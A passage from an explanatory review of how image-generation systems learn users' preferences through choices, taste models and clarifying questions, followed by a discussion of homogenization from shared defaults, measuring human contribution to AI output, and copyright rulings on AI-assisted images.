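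The pictures remained well short of the targets. When the researchers gave the computer the target and had it guide every denoising step directly, the LPIPS difference fell to 0.20. SDXL can therefore get much closer, at least with that kind of intervention, and much of the remaining difference is a steerability gap. The main results don't include the starting pictures' scores, so they don't show how much of the original distance the 50 rounds removed. The person choosing also worked towards a target image picked in advance rather than a memory.

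### Tired users and close calls

In fifty rounds of four pictures, a user looks at 200 pictures. If each round took as long as a slice in Koyama and colleagues' study, the search would last about 12 minutes. The 30 volunteers only judged finished images, so their ratings don't show whether ordinary users would tolerate such a search.

Choices also become less informative as the search gets closer to its target. Under the probability rule from the roof example, Alice picks the better of two pictures 86% of the time when they differ by 0.3, but only 57% of the time when they differ by 0.05. At 57%, an answer conveys about a seventieth of a bit. Larger steps would make her choices easier but would overshoot the target. Rajagopalan and colleagues see this as one reason MultiBO sometimes stalls, because a choice among equally good or equally bad options provides little information. Nakashima and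 colleagues found that people took longer to choose when the faces were similar, so these less informative choices may also be more tiring.

Sometimes users like neither option. One of Nakashima and colleagues' participants said that having to pick one anyway "led me in a completely different path". Other participants disliked that a face they had just rejected could come back in the next comparison. Letting users keep their current image, as Vafa and colleagues did, solves both problems. With MultiBO, users can select several pictures, which helps when one has the right roofs and another has the right kerb.

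### Getting stuck near the starting picture

A search that improves one picture step by step can end at a picture that is better than all similar pictures but still far from the target. One participant in the SwipeGANSpace study felt that the result was "almost determined by the first selected image". Always choosing the picture most similar to the target can make this worse. To reach the target street, a user may first have to choose a picture that looks less like it than the current one does, such as one with the correct layout but in winter. A user who wants the closest match will reject that picture. According to Bontrager and colleagues, some studies of interactive evolution found that attempts to breed towards a specific goal often fail.

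Users are also limited by the kinds of change they can choose from. In Vafa and colleagues' experiment, the variations came from new noise, while the prompt stayed the same. If the model rarely draws a church unless the prompt mentions one, and Alice's prompt didn't, she could keep choosing for a long time without seeing one. MultiBO can move and reshape things, but Rajagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that using only warps restricts what it can change.

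Fresh random options, like the two new vectors in each generation of Bontrager and colleagues' program, can help a user who is stuck, but they leave fewer places for refinements. Koyama and colleagues suggest showing a varied gallery first, so that the user can pick a good starting point before the detailed search.

Users could also switch between methods. In *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), people designed video game levels by selecting from generated levels and by editing the latent numbers directly. Most found the combination more powerful than either method alone. Alice could likewise type "add a church" and choose among outputs for changes she can't describe.

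### When the goal changes

Preferential Bayesian optimization usually assumes that f, the user's preference function, stays the same throughout the search. But people often change their minds when they see new options. One participant in Koyama and colleagues' study chose pictures "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". In the SwipeGANSpace study, some people's idea of the avatar changed after the program showed them a face unlike the one they had imagined.

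This helps someone looking for ideas, but it causes trouble for the program because earlier answers now describe a goal the user has given up. Suppose Alice first prefers steep roofs and then remembers that the roofs were nearly flat. Her old answers will bias the estimate towards steep roofs until enough new ones outweigh them. Koyama and colleagues propose letting users discard old answers, and Nakashima and colleagues propose giving recent answers more weight. Both remedies leave the program with less information, so the search takes longer.

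A changing goal also makes success harder to judge, because satisfied users may simply have come to want what the program produced. This is a particular risk for Alice, who after 200 pictures of similar streets may no longer be sure which details she remembers and which she has just seen. Studies that show people a fixed target, as Vafa and colleagues' did, avoid this problem, so they can't measure how often it happens.

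## Can a system infer what a user wants from behaviour and questions?

A search like MultiBO's produces one picture and keeps no record of what the user likes. If Alice came back a week later for a picture of her old school, the program would start again from nothing. Other systems build a model of the user's taste or current goal and generate from that. Taste carries over from one picture to the next, so a system can learn it from Alice's past choices. But those choices are unlikely to reveal a fact about her street, such as the dip in the kerb at the corner. She has to supply that detail herself, though a system can help by asking the right question.

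### Fifty numbers for one person's taste

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a person's taste in images with 50 numbers. The researchers started with about 512 visual attributes in categories such as art style, colour palette, composition and mood. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, labelled which attributes were present in each of 50,000 images. Estimating a separate preference for every attribute would take far more choices than most people make, so the researchers reduced the 512 yes-or-no labels to 50 scores with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. Another network then learned to score any image and its prompt along these 50 dimensions.

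The user's predicted satisfaction with image x for prompt c is a weighted sum of the scores:

r(c, x) = λ · s(c, x)

Here s is the list of 50 scores and λ is the user's own list of 50 weights. By the rule that MultiBO also uses, the probability that the user prefers image A to image B is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · (s_A − s_B)))

Suppose there were only two scores, one for muted colours and one for clutter, and Alice's weights were 1.5 and −0.5. If A scored one point higher than B on both, the weighted difference would be 1 and she would pick A 73% of the time. The program searches for the weights that make the user's recorded choices most probable. It also splits each user's weights into a part that all users share and a personal deviation, which helps when a user has made only a few choices.

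Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 people from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices between two images generated from the same prompt. They held back 50 choices per person, fitted the weights to the rest and predicted about 77% of the held-back choices correctly. Using more than 50 scores did not meaningfully improve the predictions.

The program makes a new picture by adjusting a diffusion model's starting noise in 30 steps, each meant to raise the user's predicted satisfaction. To judge the results, GPT-5.5 first wrote a profile of each user from ten of that user's recorded choices. It then chose the program's pictures over ordinary ones from Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 63.0% of comparisons. Pictures made by adding a written taste profile to the prompt won only 55.7%. None of the 631 users saw the pictures, so these percentages measure how well one model's prediction of a person's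 taste agrees with another's.

### How much of the prediction is personal?

When Bai and colleagues used one set of weights for everybody, they still predicted 69.5% of the choices. Guessing would get 50%, so shared taste accounts for almost 20 of the 27 points above chance and personal weights for fewer than 8.

Personalization can add even less for a new user. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. Their predictor, PAMELA, uses the image, the prompt, the person's demographic details and a learned list of numbers for each known user. A new user rates 15 images, and PAMELA blends the lists of the five known users whose taste looks most similar. It then picked the image the new user had rated higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, which predicts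 what people like on average, reached 64.3% without any information about the user.

PAMELA's 66.3% doesn't show that it is worse than Bai and colleagues' method, because the tests differ. Many of the pairs in PAMELA's test had almost equal ratings, and its accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers excluded pairs with close ratings. They also ran a stricter test on pairs that divided opinion, where a model of average taste can do no better than chance. PAMELA was right on 61.4% of these pairs for known users and 55.2% for new ones.

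Maerten and colleagues also had six users from the training data judge pictures made from 18 prompts. A language model repeatedly rewrote each prompt, and PAMELA picked the version whose image it predicted a particular user would like best. Pictures optimized for the person judging scored 1065 on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. Pictures optimized for someone else scored 1038, and pictures from the original prompts scored 1016. If this is the standard Elo scale, people would choose a picture optimized for them over one optimized for someone else about 54% of the time. The system captured some personal taste, but a good part of the improvement also appealed to other people.

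### Inferring the features of one picture

In relevance feedback, a technique from search engines, users mark results as relevant or not so that the program can improve the query. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to work out which features a user wants in the current picture. Its system, HRFD, shows a batch of images, and the user marks each one as liked or disliked. A vision-language model labels every image using a fixed list of features that the researchers drew up with help from five photographers. HRFD settles broad features such as art style first, then composition and colour, then details such as texture.

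For each possible value of a feature, HRFD computes an odds ratio:

OR = (liked with it × disliked without it) / (disliked with it × liked without it)

Suppose Alice sees five overcast streets and five sunny ones, and likes four of the overcast streets but only one of the sunny ones. HRFD adds 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, which gives overcast weather an odds ratio of (5 × 5)/(2 × 2), or 6.25, and sunny weather the inverse, 0.16. The program picks values for the next prompts in proportion to these ratios, so if these were the only two kinds of weather, 97.5% of the new streets would be overcast. It also uses earlier rounds, except those in which every image had the feature or none did, since they don't allow a comparison.

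Treating each feature separately helps when a user's choices seem to conflict. Participants said they often picked one image for its composition and another for its lighting. APPO, an earlier system, uses a language model to infer preferences for all features at once from the same kind of clicks, and such choices can make its inferences less accurate.

Fifteen people used both systems to match ten target images each. The model that made the candidates had also made the targets, as in the copying experiments. Participants were satisfied after an average of 11.2 rounds with HRFD and 13.9 with APPO, with a limit of 15. HRFD's images were also slightly closer to the targets, with an LPIPS difference of 0.69 compared with 0.73 for APPO. Without its broad-to-fine order, HRFD took an average of 14.6 rounds.

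The participants had training and instructions to keep their preferences stable, which users at home would not have. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that HRFD can't learn any feature missing from its list, and a list compiled with photographers is unlikely to include dips in kerbs.

### Which question to ask

A system that asks questions needs some way to represent what it doesn't know. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) use a "belief graph", which a language model builds from the prompt. The graph lists the objects that might appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, with a probability for each possibility. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, it might give a 9% probability that the food is American and a 35% probability that there is a fork. Each item also has an importance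 score, since the type of food usually matters more than the type of wood. The agent asks about uncertain attributes of important objects, offers likely answers and rebuilds the graph after each reply.

Decision theory gives a more exact rule. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking question a after conversation h as

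V(a | h) = E_o [ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

where o is the user's answer, y is the output and U is the user's satisfaction. The first term is the satisfaction to expect from the best output once the answer is known. The second is the satisfaction to expect from the best output without asking. If every possible answer would lead to the same picture, the question is worth nothing.

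Suppose the right weather is worth 4 points to Alice and the right door colour is worth 1. The system gives overcast weather a probability of 60% and sunny weather 40%, and considers four door colours equally likely. If it doesn't ask about the weather, it should guess overcast, which scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points on average. Asking would guarantee 4 points, a gain of 1.6. Asking about the door colour would raise the expected score from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 0.75. The system should therefore ask about the weather, even though it is less certain about the door colour.

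*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents APE, a system that uses a simpler score, the importance of a feature multiplied by its entropy in bits. The weather gets 4 × 0.97 = 3.9 and the door 1 × 2 = 2, so APE would also ask about the weather first. A language model writes several complete versions of what the user might want, and APE uses them to estimate the probability of each option. APE shows the options as pictures generated with the same seed, so that they differ mainly in the feature in question, and the user clicks one.

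These methods can reduce only the uncertainty that the language model represents. If 95% of its versions of Alice's street have a level kerb, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the system will probably ask about something else. If no version mentions the kerb, the system will never ask about it.

### Do the questions help people?

Wen and colleagues first tested APE with a simulated user, a language model that was given the intended result and answered questions about it. On professional design tasks, the average DreamSim similarity to that result rose from 0.554 for the original prompts to 0.611 when a language model chose its questions freely, and to 0.621 with APE's rule for choosing them. Most of the gain therefore came from asking questions at all, though APE reached a given similarity in fewer rounds.

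They then asked 128 people to create designs of their own, such as a logo or a dream bedroom. Half used APE and half rewrote prompts by hand. APE's total score was 19.8% higher on a questionnaire that covered the capability, instruction and intentionality gaps and included an overall rating. Both groups reported about the same workload. Participants found 53% of APE's questions useful, and some wanted to skip or undo questions.

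In one session, a 21-word request for a bedroom grew into a 160-word prompt over six rounds of generation. The bedroom gained pastel walls and bright pop art that the participant had not mentioned at first. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the participant discovered a preference, but the options may equally have suggested it, as with DimSteer's sliders.

Pranav M R and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to ask better questions, instead of giving it a rule. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final description.

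Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail. When it could ask none, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the gain came from asking questions rather than from better guessing. When the assistant could choose when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

In a preregistered study, 76 people each tried to match six photographs, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. They wrote a prompt while looking at the photograph, then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The table shows averages per photograph. The last two rows show how much the questions increased similarity to the photograph or its description, scored automatically on a scale where identical items score 1.

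| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity of the text to the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled the untrained assistant's gain with fewer questions, but both gains are small. The first prompts already had a median of 74 words, so there may have been little left to add. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough. People may also have tired of the trained assistant's questions, which were about 21 words longer than the untrained assistant's. The study had no group that spent the same seven minutes rewriting prompts, so it doesn't show that answering questions is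 a better use of the time.

### Questions in conversations about text

Chatbot training usually rewards each reply on its own, which favours a complete answer over a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards each reply for the conversation it leads to. For each candidate reply, it simulates the next few turns with a language model playing the user, then scores the whole conversation on its length, how engaging it was and the quality of the result. A question can therefore earn a high reward if it leads to a better document two turns later.

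In a study with 201 people who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well than training it, and one participant said it asked the same questions "over and over". One user of the trained model also had to repeat information.

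Models that ask more clarifying questions also ask more unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues tested the model on questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification in 52.8% of the ambiguous cases, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also asked in about 28% of the clear cases, compared with about 4% for GPT-4o.

A system can sometimes spare the user a correction by predicting it. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the model drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond and revises the draft before sending it. In training, the user's actual response to each draft shows whether the prediction was right. Adding this prediction task cut the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and also improved the results.

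An agent can also remember a user's corrections, so the user may not have to repeat them in later sessions. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) tests agents that remember each user's preferences, with 10,000 sessions per agent. Performance fell when users had preferences about how the agent should behave, because they spent turns correcting it instead of working on the problem.

### Learning without asking

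People also reveal preferences without answering questions. In *Premier*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point to clicks, downloads and favourites as signs of which images someone likes. Premier learns a list of numbers for each user from the images that user preferred, and uses it to adjust how the generator processes each word of the prompt. For a new user with only a few images, it learns a mixture of existing users' lists. When Premier had eight images per user, an automatic judge of personal preference scored its pictures 0.69 on average, compared with 0.40 for an unpersonalized model's.

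Signals such as downloads and likes take no effort from the user but are easy to misread. Alice might download a picture because she likes it, because she wants to show someone what went wrong, or because only the roofs are right. A like on its own also doesn't show which alternatives she would have rejected, whereas a choice between two pictures does.

### When the user is another model

Several of the results above depend on simulated users, which make it possible to train on thousands of conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such training carries over to real people. They trained copies of one assistant with different simulators, kept everything else the same, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants.

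One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. The assistant trained against it beat the original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though its reward had risen during training. Another simulator was trained to imitate real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The assistant trained against that one beat the original 58% of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to the unrealistic behaviour of role-playing models, which tend to be cooperative and orderly, while people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but using a larger imitator of real users did.

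Yet the assistants built by Wu and colleagues and by Pranav M R and colleagues did work better for real people after training with role-playing simulators. In the image study, the simulated user only had to answer questions about a fixed description, which leaves less room for unrealistic behaviour than an open conversation. The reward also counted specific details instead of relying on a general judgement of quality. However, the simulated impatient users stopped answering at random points, whereas real people stopped sooner with the better assistant.

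### Wrong inferences

Alice can fix a bad prompt by rereading it and changing a word. But if her street comes out too sunny because she used to like sunny pictures, she may not realize that a profile caused it. Bai and colleagues' method uses the same 50 weights for every prompt, so what she liked in holiday pictures can affect a picture of a grey street she remembers. They warn that personalization may reinforce biased preferences, and that learned weights may reveal sensitive information about a person.

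Some systems are designed to add things the user never chose. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who often adds a stone fireplace and a leather sofa to photographs of rooms. Users with similar taste also add wooden ceiling beams, so the system may insert beams in that person's next picture. This might please someone looking for decorating ideas, but someone trying to show what a particular room looked like would get a false detail, which they might overlook because it fits the style so well.

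One remedy is to show users what the system has inferred and let them change it. Hahn and colleagues let people edit the belief graph directly, and about 85% of their study participants found such graphs helpful. In APE, a panel next to the questions lists the requirements the system has gathered. Adding or changing an entry made up 13% of participants' actions, so some people used the panel to correct the system or to volunteer something it hadn't asked. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants never saw the description that the assistant wrote for them, so they could not have caught a mistake in it. A list of 50 weights on mixtures of attributes would be hard to check even if a program displayed it.

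Systems can also give the user's words priority over their guesses. HRFD does this by instructing the model that writes its prompts to treat the original request as fixed and the inferred features as flexible. If Alice types "overcast", an inferred preference for sunshine should not override it. This protects only what she thought to write down, so a guess about anything else still goes into the picture unless she notices and objects.

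## What decides the features that a user leaves unspecified?

If Alice asks for an overcast street with three houses, she leaves open the number of chimneys, the age of the cars and nearly everything else in the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) illustrates this with a prompt for Google's Gemini that described a bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, then listed more than a dozen terms for weather, lighting and style. Gemini drew the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but left out the requested "highly detailed wood". It also added details the prompt didn't mention, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and a human hand holding the newspaper.

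Some unspecified features come from the model's defaults, the features that training has made likely for such a prompt. Others come from hidden instructions, such as those a prompt rewriter adds, and the rest come from chance. Repeating a prompt helps tell these apart, because features that stay the same each time are probably defaults or fixed instructions. When the Office ran its prompt again, it got a very different cat. A taste profile can change the defaults for one user, but most defaults are the same for everybody. People who accept them therefore get similar outputs, even if they would have preferred different ones.

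### Why people accept the default

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) treats specifying features as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. Its model covers one feature at a time, such as how shabby the houses look. Each user has a preferred value θ, and these values are normally distributed across the population. The generator has learned this distribution and produces its mean, μ, for any user who gives no information.

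A user who wants something else sends a message s, which equals θ plus random error with variance σ_U². More effort makes the error smaller. The generator combines the message with the average:

output = w·s + (1 − w)·μ,  where w = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_U²)

Here σ_A² is the variance of preferences according to the generator's training. A precise message gets a weight w near 1, and a vague one gets a weight near 0. The user picks the precision that minimizes

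loss = E[(output − θ)²] + λI

The first term is the fidelity error, the expected squared distance between the output and the user's preference. I is the mutual information between preference and message, and λ is the penalty for conveying that information, which is high if the tool is awkward or the user is in a hurry. Anyone can also do the job without AI and get exactly what they want, at a fixed penalty Γ.

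If preferences have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the generator has learned this correctly, the loss becomes

(1 − w)²θ² + w(1 − w) − (λ/2) ln(1 − w)

The first part is the error from the pull towards the average, the second is the error from noise in the message, and the third is the penalty for effort. The table shows the best choice for four users when λ = 1 and Γ = 1.2.

| Preferred shabbiness | Best choice | Fidelity error | Cost of effort | Total loss | Average result |
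|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.86 | Accept the default | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Describe the preference | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| 3 | Work without AI | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3 |

At these parameter values, the roughly 61% of users within 0.87 of the average do best to accept the default. About 37% describe their preference, and the 1.4% who are more than 2.45 from the average work alone. The size of the last group is very sensitive to Γ. If Γ is 1.4, as in Castro and colleagues' illustration, only about one user in 20,000 would work alone.

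### Who ends up furthest from what they wanted

The total loss rises with distance from the average, so the most unusual users are the worst off. But the fidelity error is largest for users between the average and the extremes, whose preferences are just close enough to the average that describing them isn't worth the effort. In the example, that error peaks at 0.75 for users who are 0.87 from the average. These users are not especially unusual, since 39% of the population is further from the average.

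These choices lead to homogenization, meaning that people's outputs become more alike when many of them use the same generator. Suppose everyone sent messages of the same precision, with a weight of 0.7. Error in the messages would add some variation, but multiplying each message by 0.7 would remove more, leaving the outputs with 70% of the variance of the preferences. In the example, users choose different levels of precision and most send nothing. If nobody could work alone, the outputs would have about 53% of the variance of the preferences.

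A generator that drew a random value instead of giving the average would produce more varied outputs. Castro and colleagues expect this to reduce homogenization without eliminating it, and to increase the fidelity error. Someone who accepted the default in the example would get a random value with a variance of 1, adding 1 to their expected error. The street pictures would differ more from one another, but the differences would be unrelated to what each person wanted.

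A shared default also gives whoever trains the model considerable influence. Suppose the default moves from 0 to 0.1. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16 for a person who prefers 0.5, and rises from 0.25 to 0.36 for one who prefers −0.5. Their average error rises by only 0.01, so complaints would hardly reveal the change, even though both outputs have moved by 0.1. Castro and colleagues prove that users' corrections can reduce such a bias in the population's outputs, but that almost all of it remains when communicating with the model and working without it both take a lot of effort.

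The model greatly simplifies users by assuming that they know exactly what they want and can predict how the generator will respond. The gulf of envisioning consists largely of not knowing these things. Castro and colleagues chose these assumptions to show that homogenization can arise even with a perfect generator and fully informed users. The results are theorems and simulations, so they show that the mechanism is possible but don't measure how strong it is in practice.

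### Training on the outputs

The effect can compound if the next model is trained on people's outputs. The new model underestimates how much preferences vary, so it gives less weight to what users tell it. In the example, a person who prefers 1.5 gets 1.07 on average. If the learned variance fell from 1 to 0.53 and the person put in the same effort, the weight on the message would fall from 0.71 to about 0.57, and the average result would fall to about 0.85. This calculation assumes that the new distribution is normal, which is only approximately true. The person would need a more precise message to get the old result back, and some users would decide that it wasn't worth the effort.

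Whether this ends in complete uniformity depends on the users with the most unusual preferences. Castro and colleagues first assume that everyone has to use AI and that λ stays constant. If no preference lies further than some distance B from the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. This is because nobody can gain more than B² by communicating, and eventually any message precise enough to change the output takes effort that outweighs this gain. If there is no such limit, some people always have enough to gain, so the outputs never become identical in a finite number of rounds, though their variance may still shrink towards zero.

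Users' option to work without the generator prevents a collapse in variety. As the generator's outputs narrow, users with unusual preferences stop using it, and their own work brings variety back into the training data. The next model suits them better, so they return, and the narrowing starts again. Making it easier for users to say what they want also helps, but only if it happens early enough, because once a model has been trained to treat everyone's preferences as the same, what users specify no longer affects its output.

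Adding human work to the training data also helps preserve variety, and who made it matters more than how much is added. In one simulation, adding work from the most unusual 1% of people in each round kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with 0.05 when the work came from the 50% closest to the average, which mostly repeated what the model already produced. A company that filters out unusual material may therefore remove the examples that would do most to preserve variety.

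### Homogenization in experiments

Castro and colleagues cite an experiment with writers by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which found that help from generative AI could make short stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics connected with their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, and saved American participants more effort than Indian participants. Both results fit the model if the suggestions' default is closer to American writing. People whose style is further from the default have to do more work to keep it, and they still lose some of it.

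Neither experiment tests Castro and colleagues' explanation. Writers may accept a suggestion because correcting it is too much work, but they may also like it better than their own idea or not notice that it has changed their style. A more direct test would vary how hard it is to correct the suggestions. If effort is the cause, the outputs should become more alike as corrections become harder. The experiments also do not examine retraining, which happens over years and involves many sources of data.

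### How much of a text came from the user?

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to calculate the user's share of a text. They start with how surprising the output y is to a language model that hasn't seen the user's input:

I(y) = −log p(y)

They then calculate I(y | x), how surprising the same text is to a model that has seen the input x. The difference, I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x), is the information that input and output share, and the human contribution is

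φ = I(x; y) / I(y)

Suppose a poem about Alice's street has a surprise of 400 bits. If she supplies only a title and this reduces the surprise to 340 bits, her contribution is 60/400, or 15%. If she pastes in her own draft and asks the model to polish it, the surprise might fall to 30 bits, which would make her contribution 92.5%. The remaining bits reflect defaults and chance, which carry no further information about her street, by the data processing inequality.

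Xie and colleagues tested the measure on abstracts, news articles, patents and poems that models had written from a full text, a summary, a title or (except for the poems) a subject. The scores generally fell as the input became less informative. In 1,500 pairs of examples, the measure agreed with human annotators 95.93% of the time about which one had the larger human contribution. This somewhat overstates the measure's accuracy, because the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. On real ChatGPT conversations, one request to edit a text scored 92.86% and one request for creative writing scored 16.14%. The researchers calculated these scores with Llama-3 because they couldn't access ChatGPT's probabilities.

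The main weakness of φ is that it measures surprise, not importance. If Alice's story has to include a random 16-digit serial number, the number contributes about 53 bits. If she asks for a sad ending and the model would have ended the story sadly half the time anyway, her request contributes at most 1 bit, although it matters far more to the story. Length also affects the score, since the 60 bits that make up 15% of the poem would be only 1.5% of a 4,000-bit text.

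The measure also ignores choices made after generation. If Alice has the model write 64 poems from the same title and picks the best, her choice can convey up to 6 bits, but the poem gets the same score as if the model had written it first. She would also get full credit for pasting in a draft somebody else wrote. Xie and colleagues warn that informational contribution is not the same as creativity or originality, and that editing and selection may matter for copyright. Their method covers only text, so it couldn't score an image.

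### Does a prompt make someone an author?

After receiving more than 10,000 comments on AI and copyright, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. It cited the picture of the cat as evidence. In its view, a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, while the system decides how to express them. The Office considers users' lack of control even clearer when a system rewrites the prompt internally.

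In comments to the Copyright Office, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a prompt can be detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's original conception. Other commenters compared a user who keeps revising a prompt to a painter who keeps adding paint until the picture looks right. The Office replied that such a user is "re-rolling" the dice, and that picking from outputs the user didn't control isn't authorship either.

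The copying experiments only partly support this comparison, because revising prompts and choosing among pictures both tended to bring people closer to the target. But the Office asks whether a person determined the particular lines, colours and shapes, not whether users can influence a picture at all, and on that question the experiments mostly support the Office's view.

Other kinds of input can qualify for copyright. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave a generator a hand-drawn picture of a woman's face with roses, and the outline and the arrangement of the flowers remained visible in the result. The US Copyright Office registered the work, but only for those human elements. It refused to register an image made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph, partly because the photograph was no longer clearly recognizable. People can also claim copyright in a creative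 arrangement of generated pictures, as in a comic book, or in their own substantial changes to a generated picture.

The Beijing Internet Court had reached the opposite conclusion about prompts in November 2023. A user surnamed Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, which a person surnamed Liu published without permission. The court held that Li was the author because Li's choice of prompts and settings, and the later adjustments, reflected Li's own aesthetic judgement. The tools may explain part of the difference, since Stable Diffusion lets users keep the seed and change one thing at a time. But the court also gave more weight to the choices that went into the picture, while the Office looks mainly at who determined the output.

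American courts have settled only the simpler question of whether an AI system can be an author. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a ruling that an AI system can't be one (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in federal court in Colorado, Jason Allen claims to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney using more than 600 prompts. The Copyright Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen argues that the work is original enough for copyright and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. In January 2026, the Office asked the court to rule in its favour. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of that year. The case was still pending in July, according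 to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

The number of prompts may not help Allen much. The Office says that effort is legally irrelevant, because copyright protects original expression, not hard work. Six hundred prompts could convey a lot about what he wanted, or very little if most of them produced nothing he could use. Allen would have a stronger argument if he traced particular features of the picture to particular instructions.

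### Leaving things open on purpose

Many users don't want to decide everything, and Castro and colleagues' model shows why that can be sensible. The person in the example who prefers 0.86 loses 0.74 by accepting the default, but would lose 1.2 by doing the job alone. A journalist with breaking news may prefer a roughly accurate article now to an exactly accurate one in an hour. In the model, nobody is worse off for having the generator available, because everyone can still work without it.

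No user's loss includes the variety of everyone else's outputs, so each person can make a reasonable choice and the results can still become more alike, as the stories did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. If people were asked to write longer prompts for the sake of variety, they would be doing extra work mostly for others' benefit. Making preferences easier to express avoids that conflict.

The model also leaves no room for the value of surprise, because every departure from the user's preference is a loss. Real users sometimes welcome changes they hadn't planned, like those DimSteer's sliders suggested. Someone looking for ideas may get little from a generator that does exactly what the prompt says.

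Letting chance decide the unspecified features is most useful when people can choose among the results. If those features make some pictures more appealing than others, and that appeal is normally distributed, the best of four independent pictures will on average be about one standard deviation more appealing than a single one. A generator that returned almost the same picture each time would offer hardly any of this benefit, even if that picture were quite good.
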